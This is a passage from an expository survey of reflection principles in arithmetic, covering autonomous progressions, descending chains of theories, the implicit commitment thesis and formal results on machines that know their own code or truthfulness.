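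PA cannot fully express that an ordering is a well-ordering, because that is a claim about all sets of numbers. But for every ordinal below ε0, PA proves induction up to that ordinal for each arithmetical formula, so the progression may continue to any stage below ε0. The theories at those stages prove induction along longer orderings, which permit further stages.

In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) calculate how much strength repeated reflection adds. They start from ACA0, which has the same arithmetical theorems as PA but can also express statements about sets of numbers, and repeatedly add reflection for statements of the form "for every set X, …". After α steps, the system proves well-orderedness for orderings of every type below ε_α. The ordinal ε1 is the next one after ε0 that towers of ω cannot reach from below, ε2 is the next after that, and so on.

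Starting from ordinals below ε_0, we therefore get ordinals below ε_{ε_0}, then below ε_{ε_{ε_0}}, and so on. The process stops at the first ordinal κ for which ε_κ = κ. Each stage before κ proves well-orderedness only for orderings shorter than κ, so we cannot reach κ from any permitted stage.

The corresponding result for uniform reflection over PA appears in Halbach's slides, with two question marks after Feferman's name. The autonomous progression proves the same arithmetical theorems as a theory with truth predicates at all finite levels, where each predicate applies to sentences containing only truth predicates from lower levels. If each step adds a new truth predicate instead of only reflection axioms, the progression reaches every level below Γ0, a much larger ordinal.

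The systems remain consistent at these limits. Someone who accepts all the permitted stages can still add the claim that their union is sound, but the stages do not prove that the required ordering is a well-ordering.

A truth predicate can cause a different problem when it applies to sentences that contain it. Halbach starts with PA and a predicate "true" that applies to every sentence of the extended language. Under its axioms, for example, a negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not. This base theory proves no arithmetical sentence that PA doesn't already prove. Repeatedly adding "everything the previous system proves is true" produces a sequence of stronger systems. The finite stages and their union, stage ω, prove no false arithmetical sentences, but stage ω + 1 is inconsistent.

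The soundness argument for L+1 does not apply here because it requires a fixed interpretation that makes L's axioms true, and no single interpretation of "true" over the natural numbers works for all the finite stages of this sequence. For some formula φ(x), the union proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but also proves that φ fails for some number. The next reflection step exposes this conflict, as uniform reflection did for the theory V.

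### Endless descending chains

So far each system has proved an earlier one sound. We can also ask whether each system in an endless sequence T_0, T_1, T_2, ... could prove the next one consistent. We would want this if every machine had to verify the successor it builds.

Such a chain cannot loop back to its start. Suppose T_0 proves Con(T_1) and T_1 proves Con(T_2). Then T_0 also proves Con(T_2), because T_1 could verify any inconsistency in T_2, which would make T_1 inconsistent. A loop would therefore give a proof in T_0 of its own consistency.

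If the chain never returns to an earlier theory, this argument doesn't apply. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, state the basic theorem, which Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay proved in answer to a question of Haim Gaifman. It has two parts:

- There is a computable sequence of sound extensions of PA, each with a computable list of axioms, in which every T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}).
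- There is no computable sequence of consistent extensions of PA, each with a computable list of axioms, for which PA proves the general statement "for every n, T_n proves Con(T_{n+1})".

We can prove the first part by adapting a construction by Albert Visser that Łełyk and Walsh present. Let T_n be PA + Con(T_{n+1}) if no number up to n codes a ZF proof of a contradiction, and let T_n be PA otherwise. The diagonal lemma justifies this self-referential definition.

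Assume that ZF is consistent. Then the second case never occurs, and the chain has no last new theory. ZF can still prove that if ZF were inconsistent and m were the first number to code a contradiction, then T_m would be PA, T_{m−1} would be PA + Con(PA), and so on back to T_0, and all of these theories would be consistent. ZF therefore proves that if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. If T_0 were inconsistent, ZF could verify this and deduce its own consistency, which is impossible. So T_0 is consistent.

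Since T_0 proves Con(T_1), T_1 is consistent, and the same argument applies to each later theory in the chain. Every added axiom Con(T_{n+1}) is therefore true, so every T_n is sound. For each particular n, PA can prove that T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}), but the definition gives this for all n only if ZF is consistent, which PA does not prove.

For the second part, Pakhomov and Walsh give a proof, here stated for PA. Let D be the statement that some program lists a sequence with these properties:

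1. T_0 is consistent.
2. For every n, T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}).
3. PA proves property 2.

Suppose a sequence of the forbidden kind exists, so that D is true. We reason in PA + D. T_0 extends PA, so it proves that the chain continues from T_1 onwards in the required way, and it also proves that T_1 is consistent. T_0 therefore proves D, with T_1 as the first theory of the chain. Since T_0 is consistent, so is PA + D.

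This reasoning shows that PA + D proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + D is therefore inconsistent, so PA refutes D. Since PA is sound, D is false. This contradicts the assumption that D is true, so no such sequence can exist.

### Stronger claims about the next system

The proof needs PA to prove the general statement because T_0 must prove facts about the rest of the chain, not just about T_1. This assumption is unnecessary if each system is Σ2-sound, meaning that all its Σ2 theorems are true, and proves that the next system is Σ2-sound. The general statement is Π2 because it has the form "for every n there is a proof", and a Σ2-sound theory stays consistent when we add any true Π2 sentence. So T_0 plus the general statement is consistent even if T_0 does not prove that statement, and the rest of the argument works as before.

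Pakhomov and Walsh's results give a sharp boundary for computable sequences of theories with computable lists of axioms:

| Each system has this property and proves that the next one has it | Can the chain be endless? |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Yes, but PA cannot prove the general statement for the whole chain |
| Σ1-soundness | Yes |
| Σ2-soundness | No |

Full soundness implies Σ2-soundness, so a computable chain of sound systems cannot continue forever if each proves uniform reflection for the next. Visser constructed an endless chain with all the uniform reflection axioms, using theories that are consistent but not sound. His definition is like the one above, but with uniform reflection for T_{n+1} in place of Con(T_{n+1}). The argument through ZF still shows that every theory is consistent, but it no longer shows that the axioms are true, because the truth of T_0's axioms requires T_1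 to be sound, which requires T_2 to be sound, and so on. Łełyk and Walsh note that these theories are not even Σ1-sound.

Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov asked whether an infinite sequence of Σ2-sound theories, each proving the next one Σ2-sound, can exist if no program can list it. Łełyk and Walsh found that it can, but how complex a formula is needed to define the sequence depends on how the formula specifies the theories. If it specifies each theory's axioms directly, a Π1 formula is enough. If it specifies a program for each theory, and each theory must prove the next one Σ2-sound under that description, no Σ2 formula works but a Π2 formula does.

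For theories about sets of numbers, a strong enough soundness claim rules out every endless chain, computable or not. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that extensions of ACA0 cannot form an endless chain in which each theory's theorems of the form "for every set X, …" are true and each theory proves this of the next. They offer this as a partial explanation of why the theories mathematicians actually use seem to be ordered by strength with no endless descent, while all the known descending chains are artificial.

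### Descending truth predicates

Visser's 1989 work on the liar paradox leads to a related result about truth. Suppose a language has predicates True_0, True_1, True_2 and so on, where each True_n applies to sentences whose truth predicates all have subscripts larger than n. For example, True_0 applies to sentences containing True_1, and True_1 applies to sentences containing True_2, without end. No predicate applies to sentences that contain it, which should prevent the ordinary liar paradox.

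Halbach describes a theory, IRT, that adds the usual axioms for all these predicates to PA. Any proof uses axioms for only finitely many of them, and we can interpret those predicates by starting with the largest subscript and working back to True_0. Every arithmetical theorem of IRT is therefore true. But no single interpretation over the natural numbers satisfies all the axioms.

A version of Yablo's paradox shows why. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Y_n equivalent to "for every k > n, Y_k is not true", using True_{n+1} for "true". Suppose all the predicates had their intended meanings. If Y_0 held, every later sentence would fail, including Y_1. But Y_1 would also hold, because every sentence after it would fail. So Y_0 fails, and the same reasoning shows that every other Y_n fails. But if every sentence after Y_0 fails, then Y_0 holds, which contradicts the previous step.

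Let IRT_{>0} be the part of IRT without True_0. IRT has a truth predicate for the whole language of IRT_{>0}, yet it does not prove that everything IRT_{>0} proves is true. Halbach derives from Visser's work that IRT becomes inconsistent if we add either this claim or uniform reflection for IRT. Renaming True_1 as True_0, True_2 as True_1 and so on turns IRT_{>0} into IRT, so adding the claim to IRT is close to adding the claim that IRT itself is sound, even though no truth predicate in IRT applies to sentences that contain that same predicate.

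## Does accepting L justify believing that L is sound?

L+1 proves Con(L) and much else that L does not, so someone who accepts only L cannot derive L's soundness from it. Many logicians hold that accepting L nevertheless commits a person to its soundness, a view they call the implicit commitment thesis.

The thesis goes back to Solomon Feferman's work on repeated reflection. In 1962 he wrote that the axioms added at each stage "express a certain trust" in the earlier ones. Horsten's *On Reflection* (2021) quotes this remark and a stronger one from 1988, that reflection uncovers what one "ought to accept, on the same fundamental grounds" as the original system. In a 1991 passage that Halbach quotes, Feferman wrote that the acceptability of the larger systems is implicit in accepting the first.

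*Reflecting on believability* (Głowacki and Łełyk, 2024) distinguishes two readings of "committed". The stronger is that anyone who accepts L is obliged to accept further statements that L does not prove, and the weaker is that they are entitled to accept those statements but may decline. Authors also differ on which statements these are. A 2026 formulation by Maciej Głowacki and Matteo Zicchetti, which Halbach quotes, gives consistency as its example, a much weaker claim than soundness.

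For Horsten, fully accepting L means believing its axioms and being willing to act on them, for instance by building a bridge whose design relies on theorems of L. Nobody can consider all the axioms of PA one by one, so accepting PA includes a disposition to believe any induction axiom that comes up. Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* that even using L only as a convenient instrument carries some commitments, though weaker ones.

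The thesis can't hold for every system. Halbach gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. It already settles every sentence in its language, so accepting it can't commit anyone to more sentences in that language. PA plus ¬Con(PA) is consistent but disproves its own consistency statement. The philosopher Walter Dean therefore stated the thesis only for ω-consistent systems with enough arithmetic. A system is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula φ(x), it proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on but also proves that φ fails for some number. Halbach rejects this kind of restriction. He thinks a person must be able to tell whether the thesis applies to their system, and they usually can't tell whether the system is ω-consistent without already knowing something close to what the thesis is supposed to give them.

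### Can someone accept L and stop there?

Dean stated the thesis in 2015 to criticise it. He argued that some views about the foundations of mathematics justify a particular system and nothing stronger. He called such a system epistemically stable. If accepting L always brought a justified commitment to some sentence D that L does not prove, any view that justified L would also justify L plus D, and no system could be stable.

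One of his examples is finitism, which accepts only reasoning about particular finite objects and computations on them. William Tait argued that finitist mathematics is exactly what PRA (primitive recursive arithmetic) proves. The finitist can see that each principle of PRA is correct when it comes up, but judging all of them at once would require a general concept of function, which the finitist does not have. As an earlier section noted, PRA plus uniform reflection over PRA has the same theorems as PA, so a finitist committed to uniform reflection over PRA would also have to accept induction for every arithmetical formula, which finitists decline to do.

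Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's thesis that PA captures exactly the truths we can recognise from our grasp of the natural numbers alone. Con(PA) is a sentence about numbers, but on this view we can see that it is true only by treating it as a sentence about proofs, so the grasp of numbers that justifies PA does not justify Con(PA).

This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone who accepts L must accept its soundness, but it leaves open whether they may. Horsten concedes that there is nothing wrong with accepting PA and no more, and he defends only the weaker claim that someone who accepts PA may also accept its soundness. In *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, Nicolai and Piazza (2019) look for a compromise by dividing the commitment into a fixed core, which everyone who accepts the system must accept, and a part that varies with their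 reasons for accepting it. Reflection can belong to the variable part, so a finitist can accept the core without reflection.

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) defends the thesis with an argument from mathematical certainty, and formulates it to avoid Dean's objection. Certainty does make the stable positions harder to hold, because someone who is certain of every axiom of PA, and that logic never leads from truths to a falsehood, can hardly think that PA might prove 0 = 1. A defender of Dean can reply that being certain of each axiom is different from being certain of all of them together, which requires thinking about PA as a whole. A person can use PA without ever doing that.

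### Two principles that yield uniform reflection

In 2022, Łełyk and Nicolai asked what follows if a person's implicit commitments satisfy two modest conditions, without trying to say what accepting a system is. C(L) denotes the commitments of someone who accepts L. The conditions refer to a very weak theory of arithmetic, which can prove facts about efficient computations and little else.

- **Invariance.** Suppose the weak theory proves that an efficient program turns every proof in L into a proof of the same sentence in L′. Then C(L′) includes everything in C(L).
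- **Reflection.** Suppose the weak theory proves that φ(n) is an axiom of L for every number n. Then "for every x, φ(x)" is in C(L).

Invariance is based on the idea that commitments should depend on what a system proves, not on how we choose its axioms. The idea behind the reflection condition is that someone who accepts an axiom for each number also accepts the generalisation to all numbers.

Together the two conditions imply that C(L) contains uniform reflection for L. Take any formula φ(x).

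1. For any particular numbers m and n, L proves "if m codes a proof in L of φ(n), then φ(n)". This is explicit reflection, which needs no new axiom. The weak theory can verify that L proves all these sentences.
2. Let L′ be L with all of these sentences added as axioms. L proves each of them already, so an efficient program turns proofs in L′ into proofs in L. By invariance, C(L) includes everything in C(L′).
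3. The weak theory proves that the sentence for m and n is an axiom of L′, for all m and n. By the reflection condition, C(L′) contains the generalisation "for every x and y, if y codes a proof in L of φ(x), then φ(x)".
4. By step 2, C(L) contains this generalisation too. It implies the uniform reflection axiom for φ.

Neither condition adds strength by itself. Invariance holds if we let C(L) be L. If the axioms of L come in schemes, as those of PA do, the generalisations that the reflection condition adds to L prove nothing new in the language of L. Both conditions hold if C(L) contains just what L plus uniform reflection proves, so they don't commit anyone to more than that.

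Without the requirement that the weak theory prove the equivalence, invariance would commit everyone who accepts PA to every true Π1 sentence. This is because PA*, the unusual description of PA from the previous section, has the same axioms as PA if a certain Π1 sentence is true, and the consistency of PA* implies that sentence. The weak theory can verify that proofs in PA* turn into proofs in PA only if it can derive the Π1 sentence from Con(PA), so the conditions give nothing beyond what Con(PA) gives.

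The conditions may not persuade someone who doubts the thesis. Suppose L proves φ(n) for every n, and the weak theory can verify this. We can then make all these theorems into axioms, apply the reflection condition, and use invariance to return to L. Together, the conditions therefore let us infer "for every n, φ(n)" from "for every n, L proves φ(n)". This is uniform reflection as a rule, which an earlier section showed gives Con(PA) immediately. Dean's finitist could accept the reflection condition for axioms that they grasp as a single scheme, but reject it for a list assembled from theorems. Still, the derivation shows that anyone who rejects uniform reflection must deny either that their commitments stay the same when theorems become axioms, or that accepting an axiom for every number commits them to the generalisation.

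### Entitlement without proof

Horsten argues that someone who accepts PA can come to know that PA is consistent without justifying that claim. He relies on Crispin Wright's account of what we may take for granted in an inquiry. When we consult a watch, we presuppose that it works. We can check the watch, but some presuppositions are too basic to check. Wright's main example is the existence of an external world. If I have hands, there is an external world, but my experience supports the belief that I have hands only if I can already rely on there being one. Wright concludes that we are entitled to rely on such a presupposition if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would depend on assumptions that are no more secure.

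For someone doing arithmetic in PA, the consistency of PA is such a presupposition. Wright thinks this kind of entitlement permits trust but not belief. Horsten thinks reflection can turn the trust into belief, in three stages:

1. The mathematician notices that they accept the basic axioms of PA, any induction axiom and the rules of logic. They infer by induction on the length of proofs that they are disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
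2. They realise that if they derived a contradiction in PA, they would have to give up some of its axioms. They can now either become less confident in PA or form the belief that PA is consistent.
3. They code proofs as numbers, as Gödel did, and come to believe the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

The belief in consistency enters at the second stage without argument. Horsten says the mathematician is still entitled to it, because it would be irrational to have complete confidence in every axiom while treating a contradiction as a real possibility. But the mathematician may instead lower their confidence in the axioms. Horsten reports knowing mathematicians who take this more cautious attitude towards ZFC, the set theory ZF with the axiom of choice. The induction arguments in the first and third stages use new vocabulary, but the systems needed for them prove no new arithmetical theorems,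 so these stages do not introduce Con(PA).

The mathematician's original belief in PA must have been justified. Horsten contrasts this with a person who believes everything a guru teaches just because they assume he is holy. This person may notice their reliance on the guru and conclude that he is reliable, but they are not entitled to that conclusion, because reflection does not improve on the justification they started with.

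Halbach objects that Horsten's version of the thesis fails for PA plus ¬Con(PA). But Horsten's claim covers only theories that a person knows, and nobody can know a theory with a false axiom. The objection is more serious combined with Halbach's demand that a person be able to tell whether the thesis applies to them. Someone who believes PA plus ¬Con(PA) may go through the same three stages and notice no difference until they find the contradiction. Halbach also points out that we should not take soundness on trust, since logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic. He would not accept Horsten's reasoning in place of a proof in a logic exam.

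Even if Horsten is right, his argument covers only consistency, and he says that stronger reflection principles would need a separate investigation. PA plus Con(PA) is weaker than PA+1. If the mathematician could repeat the step from a system to its consistency, they would obtain Con(PA), then Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on. By Goryachev's theorem, adding all these sentences to PA gives every Π1 theorem of PA+1, though not all of its other theorems. But each repetition requires justification for the system reached so far, and the mathematician has only an entitlement to the axiom they have just added, not a justification for it.

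In 2017 Cezary Cieśliński proposed an alternative that does reach soundness. He adds to a system K a predicate for "believable", an axiom that every theorem of K is believable, and a rule that if each instance of a generalisation is provably believable, the generalisation is believable. K proves each instance of explicit reflection, so each instance is believable, and the rule makes reflection for K believable. If K has suitable basic axioms about truth, the expanded theory also shows that global reflection is believable. Cieśliński then allows a move from "this is believable" to accepting the statement, but only if there are no overriding reasons against it.

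Głowacki and Łełyk judge that their technical results favour this theory over its main competitors. Cieśliński also wanted the theory to support the view that truth has little content of its own, but Głowacki and Łełyk argue that its present form doesn't. For the question of soundness, the vulnerable part is the generalisation rule for believability. The rule plays the same role as Łełyk and Nicolai's two conditions, so someone who resists the step from each instance to all of them will resist this rule too. The last step at least lets a person change their mind when reflection leads to an absurd conclusion.

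### The ordinary argument for soundness

Most people who believe that PA is sound would give a simpler reason, which is that its axioms are true and the rules of logic preserve truth. To turn this into a proof, we add to PA a predicate True(x) that applies to codes of arithmetical sentences. The new axioms state that an equation is true exactly when its two sides have the same value, that a negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not, and so on for the other logical words. In particular, "for every x, φ(x)" is true exactly when φ(n) is true for every number n. We also allow induction for formulas that contain "True". The proof then has four steps:

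1. The handful of basic axioms are true, because we can check them one at a time.
2. Every induction axiom is true. Take any formula ψ(x), and suppose that ψ(0) is true and that ψ(n + 1) is true whenever ψ(n) is. By induction on n, applied to the formula "ψ(n) is true", every ψ(n) is true. So "for every x, ψ(x)" is true. This one use of induction covers all the induction axioms of PA.
3. The rules of logic lead only from true sentences to true sentences.
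4. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof is true. PA is therefore sound, and since 0 = 1 is not true, PA is consistent.

By Tarski's theorem, PA cannot define "True", so it can't express the argument. Adding the word to PA's language isn't enough, because steps 2 and 4 apply induction to formulas that contain it, and PA's induction axioms cover only arithmetical formulas. According to *Minimising disquotational truth* (Brocci and Leigh, 2026), the philosopher Vann McGee argued that the additional mathematical strength comes from extending induction to formulas containing "True". He defended this extension on the ground that accepting induction means accepting it for any new vocabulary we may later come to understand, not just for the formulas of a fixed language.

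If McGee is right about what accepting induction involves, then a person who accepts PA and understands arithmetical truth already has everything needed for the soundness argument. A defender of Isaacson's thesis has to say that such a person accepts more than PA. That seems correct if PA means the formal system, since a formal system has a fixed language. But then hardly any mathematician accepts only PA, because almost all of them would apply induction to a newly defined property.

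The argument is harder to make for systems whose axioms do not fall into finitely many schemes, such as IRT, the theory from the previous section with an endless descending list of truth predicates. For such a system, we may be able to prove individually that each axiom is true without being able to prove the general statement that all of them are true.

### What is the soundness argument worth?

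Nearly everyone agrees that the argument is valid, but philosophers disagree about whether it can give anyone a reason to believe that PA is consistent. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness Arguments for Consistency and Transmission Failure*, lists Michael Dummett, Jean-Yves Girard and Crispin Wright among those who see little value in it, and Stewart Shapiro and Horsten among those who see some.

Zicchetti traces the disagreement to a general question about justification, which philosophers have mostly discussed in connection with perception. Suppose I see my hands. Liberals hold that this justifies me in believing that I have hands, as long as I have no reason to distrust my eyes. Conservatives hold that I also need prior justification for thinking that my eyes are reliable. Zicchetti shows that if liberalism is right, the soundness argument can extend a person's justification for the axioms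 of PA to its consistency. Under conservatism it can't, because the person would need justification for believing that PA is consistent before they could be justified in believing its axioms. He has since argued more directly that soundness arguments cannot justify their conclusions, and that they should not convince a person who is reasonably open-minded about consistency.

He seems right about the open-minded person. The soundness argument uses all of PA plus axioms for truth and more induction, so anyone with real doubts about PA's consistency has at least as much reason to doubt the system used to make the argument. Horsten's example favours the liberals. His mathematician has checked the axioms against a clear conception of the natural numbers but has never thought about consistency. This person learns something by carrying out the argument, and their reason for believing it is as good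 as their reason for believing the axioms.

Attempting a soundness argument can also reveal an error, but not reliably. For PA plus ¬Con(PA), the argument ends in a contradiction, because the axioms for truth prove Con(PA). If ZF is consistent, PA plus "ZF is inconsistent" also has a false axiom, yet the same four steps go through, because a person who accepts the added axiom will also accept that it is true. No contradiction results, just as none results from this theory's reflection axioms. The argument then "proves" that an unsound theory is sound. It can show that a theory is sound if its axioms are true, but the evidence for the axioms has to come from elsewhere.

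### Is implicit commitment a delusion?

In March 2026 Halbach suggested that the whole idea is a mistake. His main argument, which he calls the overthinking objection, is that on this view a person who accepts a reasonable system may implicitly commit themselves to every sentence. That is absurd, he argues, so the thesis must be false.

The reasonable system in Halbach's main example is the theory from the previous section, which adds to PA a truth predicate that applies to every sentence of the extended language. He regards it as the natural theory for proving that logic is sound. Without such a predicate, we can't even state that every sentence of the whole language of the form "φ or not φ" is true. The theory's arithmetical theorems are all true, and it has interpretations over the ordinary natural numbers, so it is ω-consistent.

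The thesis commits someone who accepts this theory to its soundness, and then to the soundness of each stronger theory that results. The union of the finite stages, stage ω, is ω-inconsistent, and stage ω + 1 is inconsistent, which commits the person to 0 = 1. Halbach tested whether the problem comes from having a truth predicate that applies to sentences containing it. It does not, because IRT has no such predicate and still becomes inconsistent after a single step of uniform reflection.

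Halbach then offers a suspicion about why the thesis seems plausible. When we consider PA, we quickly bring in the structure of natural numbers, or a theory of truth, and put together an informal soundness proof. Then we forget the additional assumptions and credit the result to our acceptance of PA. With less familiar systems, we are less confident, and it is unclear what the additional assumptions should be. On this account, stronger systems show what we can prove with certain further resources, which were never implicit in the original system. Halbach says that judging the objection properly would take more examples and a sharper statement of the thesis.

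A defender of the thesis could reply that the example is not a reasonable system. Brocci and Leigh describe a requirement from earlier work that a theory of truth is trustworthy only if it is consistent with its own reflection principles. The theory FS, which is close to Halbach's stage ω, fails this test, but Halbach's starting theory passes, because adding reflection to it once keeps it consistent. To exclude the starting theory, the defender would have to require that reflection stay consistent however often we repeat it. The thesis would then apply only to systems for which it causes no trouble, and a person would need to know a lot about repeated reflection to tell what they were committed to.

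The defender might also limit the thesis to a single step. This avoids the contradiction for the first example but not for IRT. The defender must also explain why a person who has just accepted a stronger system isn't committed to that system's soundness in the same way. On the entitlement reading, the explanation is that the ω-inconsistency of stage ω is a good reason to stop, since both Wright's entitlement and Cieśliński's last step no longer apply when there is a good reason against the conclusion.

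A third reply requires a soundness proof in a theory of truth at each step, and never adds reflection as a bare axiom. Halbach accepts that IRT then causes no problem. But this reply gives up much of the thesis, because the justification for believing that L is sound now comes from the theory of truth, as he suspected.

Repeated reflection over a sound L adds only truths as long as the stages follow a genuine well-ordering, so his examples do not threaten PA itself. Halbach says he is still looking for a natural system that becomes inconsistent only after many repetitions of local or uniform reflection. The examples still count against the claim that acceptance alone creates the commitment, since a person can have good reasons to accept a theory with no false arithmetical theorems and still be wrong to affirm everything that repeated reflection adds. The case for believing that PA is sound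 rests on our understanding of the numbers that PA describes. Someone with that understanding is justified in moving to PA+1, but accepting the formal axioms without it would not be enough.

### Would any of these justifications support Self-L?

The soundness argument supports L+1, but an earlier section showed that it is circular for Self-L. We would have to assume that Self-L is sound to establish that its axioms are true.

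Łełyk and Nicolai's conditions imply that someone who accepts L is committed to reflection for L, but not that they are committed to reflection for C(L), the collection of all their commitments. If L is sound, then L plus uniform reflection for L is consistent and satisfies both conditions. If a third condition required C(L) to contain the reflection axioms for C(L) itself, any C(L) that a program could list would be inconsistent, by the same seven-line proof as Self-L.

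Horsten's entitlement concerns only consistency, so its self-referential counterpart is the axiom A, "L plus this axiom is consistent". Entitlement to believe A requires that there be no sufficient reason to believe that A is false, but L refutes A, so anyone who accepts L has a conclusive reason to believe that it is false. The mathematician may believe that PA is consistent. If they then ask whether PA plus this new belief is consistent, they need a further belief about that larger system, because PA refutes any statement that asserts its own consistency with PA.

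Cieśliński's theory comes closest to a general justification for trusting one's own conclusions, because its believability predicate applies to sentences that contain the predicate. It avoids the contradiction because a person moves from "φ is believable" to φ by a judgement made outside the theory, and other reasons can override that judgement. If we added "if φ is believable, then φ" as an axiom for every φ, and could still infer within the theory that each of its theorems is believable, the theory would be inconsistent by Montague's theorem.

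## What must be given up for a system to assert its own soundness consistently?

The seven-line proof that Self-L is inconsistent needs a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, the soundness axiom for that sentence, and necessitation. A system that lacks one of these may be able to assert its own soundness, or something close to it, without contradiction. Timothy Carlson and Samuel Alexander studied machines that cannot identify their own program and so cannot construct the sentence. Dan Willard limited the system's claim about itself to consistency and weakened its arithmetic until it could no longer refute that claim. Nik Weaver replaced "true" in the soundness claim with "assertible".

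### Knowing one's code and knowing one's truthfulness

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander 2018) treats a machine as the list of sentences that some program prints. The sentences are in the language of arithmetic with an added operator K, where Kφ means that φ is on the list. The machine "knows" φ only in this sense, so it need not be conscious or intelligent. It is factive if everything it knows is true.

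Alexander assumes that the machine is factive, that it knows all tautologies and all the axioms of PA, and that it knows ψ whenever it knows φ and φ → ψ. It also knows that it has these logical and arithmetical abilities. Two further kinds of self-knowledge are then possible:

- The machine knows its own factivity if K(Kφ → φ) holds for every sentence φ.
- The machine knows its own code if there is a number e such that K(Kφ ↔ e lists φ) holds for every sentence φ.

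Here "e lists φ" is the arithmetical sentence stating that program e eventually prints the code of φ. A machine that knows only the theorems of PA is factive if PA is sound, but it does not know that it is factive, because PA has no axioms about K.

Both kinds of self-knowledge consist of infinitely many separate sentences. A machine that knows its own factivity knows Kφ → φ for each φ, but it need not know the single sentence "everything I know is true". Local and global reflection differ in the same way. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) therefore describes such a machine as knowing its truthfulness "in a local sense".

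William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that no machine of this kind can know both its factivity and its code. Alexander gives a short proof. Suppose a machine knows its factivity and its code e, and let γ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "e does not list γ". Since the machine knows that e is its code, it knows that Kγ is equivalent to "e lists γ", and therefore that γ is equivalent to ¬Kγ.

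The contradiction then arises as in the knower paradox. Since the machine also knows Kγ → γ, it can derive γ and therefore knows it. But factivity and the equivalence give ¬Kγ. The proof requires the machine to know that it is factive, not merely to be factive. Earlier arguments that a machine cannot know its own code also relied on this assumption, though not always explicitly. Reinhardt's version included it in a general requirement that the machine know the basic principles of knowledge.

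A machine's knowledge of its own code matters because the diagonal lemma does not apply directly to K, which is an operator like the box in S4. A machine that knows its code can translate Kφ into an arithmetical claim about the Gödel number of φ, and the lemma applies to that claim.

### A machine that knows it is truthful

To build a factive machine that knows it is factive, let Σ be PA plus the assumptions above, including Kφ → φ for every φ. Alexander, simplifying earlier work by Carlson and Stewart Shapiro, defines Kφ to be true exactly when φ is true and Σ proves φ. This definition is not circular, because φ is shorter than Kφ.

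Every sentence Kφ → φ is then true by stipulation, and Σ proves it because it is an axiom. It therefore meets both conditions for being known, so K(Kφ → φ) is true. Similar checks show that the other axioms of Σ are true, so everything Σ proves is true. The requirement that φ be true was therefore redundant, and the machine knows exactly what Σ proves. It counts as a machine because a program can list those sentences.

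The machine affirms that everything it knows is true, including what it knows about its own knowledge, but this gives it no new arithmetical theorems. If we erase every K from a proof in Σ, the axioms about K become tautologies or theorems of PA. For example, Kφ → φ becomes φ → φ. So any purely arithmetical sentence that Σ proves is already a theorem of PA. The machine knows ¬K(0 = 1), which means "I do not know that 0 = 1", but it does not know Con(PA), which PA+1 proves in one line. It cannot connect K with proofs from a particular list of axioms.

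Reinhardt conjectured that a machine can know that it is truthful and also know that it is a machine, as long as it does not know which one. Carlson proved this in 2000. For each formula φ(x), the two relevant claims differ in the position of "there is":

- K(there is an e such that, for every x, Kφ(x) ↔ e lists x)
- There is an e such that K(for every x, Kφ(x) ↔ e lists x)

In both claims, e is a program that lists the numbers x for which the machine knows φ(x). The first claim, which Reinhardt called the strong mechanistic thesis, is that the machine knows some such program exists. The second is that there is a particular program that the machine knows lists these numbers. According to *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018), Reinhardt found an instance of the second claim that contradicts knowledge of factivity. Carlson showed that the first claim is compatible with knowledge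 of factivity for every φ.

The construction using Σ does not prove Carlson's theorem. We first showed that the axioms are true, and only then that a program can list the machine's knowledge. If one of the axioms is that such a program exists, the argument becomes circular.

Carlson avoided the circle by attaching ordinals to K, a method that Alexander explains and extends. Each operator K^α refers only to what follows from axioms whose ordinals are all below α. The axiom K^α φ → φ is then about an earlier part of the theory, and induction on α shows that it is true, much as each stage of repeated reflection is sound if the earlier ones are. Removing the ordinals again is harder. Any single proof uses finitely many ordinals, and Carlson's results on the structure of the ordinals show that we can often replace large ones with smaller ones arranged in the same pattern. It follows that K^α φ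 has the same truth value for α = ε0, ε0·2, ε0·3 and so on, whenever φ contains only smaller ordinals. We can therefore erase the ordinals at these levels without changing which sentences are true.

### A machine that knows its own code

Alexander also built a machine that knows which program it is. For each number e, let Σ_e contain PA, the assumptions about knowledge other than factivity, and the sentence "Kφ ↔ e lists φ" for every φ. Σ_e also contains the claims that the machine knows each of these axioms. Given e, a program can list everything that Σ_e proves. By the recursion theorem, there is an e for which program e lists exactly what Σ_e proves.

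Let Kφ mean that Σ_e proves φ. The axioms about the machine's code are true because of how we chose e, and it is easy to check that the remaining axioms are true too. So everything Σ_e proves is true, which means the machine is factive.

The same reasoning was circular for Self-L, because we needed to know that Self-L was sound to check its axioms. Σ_e has no axiom of the form Kφ → φ, so we can check its axioms first and then conclude that it is sound. The machine does not reach this conclusion itself. It can translate K into a formula about a program's output, so Löb's theorem applies to it, and it knows Kφ → φ only when it also knows φ. It therefore does not even know ¬K(0 = 1).

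Only the machine that does not know its own code asserts its own soundness. A machine that does know its code is in much the same position as PA, which can describe its own proofs in full detail but cannot prove that they are reliable.

### Theories that refer to one another

*Self-referential theories* extends these results to infinitely many theories T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, with a separate operator for provability in each. Alexander arranges the theories in an ordering that a program can list and that has no endless descending chain. He then constructs two families in which every theory is true:

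- In one family, each theory gives the exact code of every theory, including its own, and affirms the truth of every theory below it.
- In the other family, each theory affirms its own truth and the truth of every theory below it. It gives the exact codes only of the theories below it, and affirms that every theory has some code.

As with single machines, a theory affirms the truth of a theory by having one axiom for each formula. In the family with all the exact codes, each theory affirms only the truth of theories earlier in the ordering, so we can prove the theories true by working up the ordering. For the family whose theories affirm their own truth, the proof needs Carlson's method.

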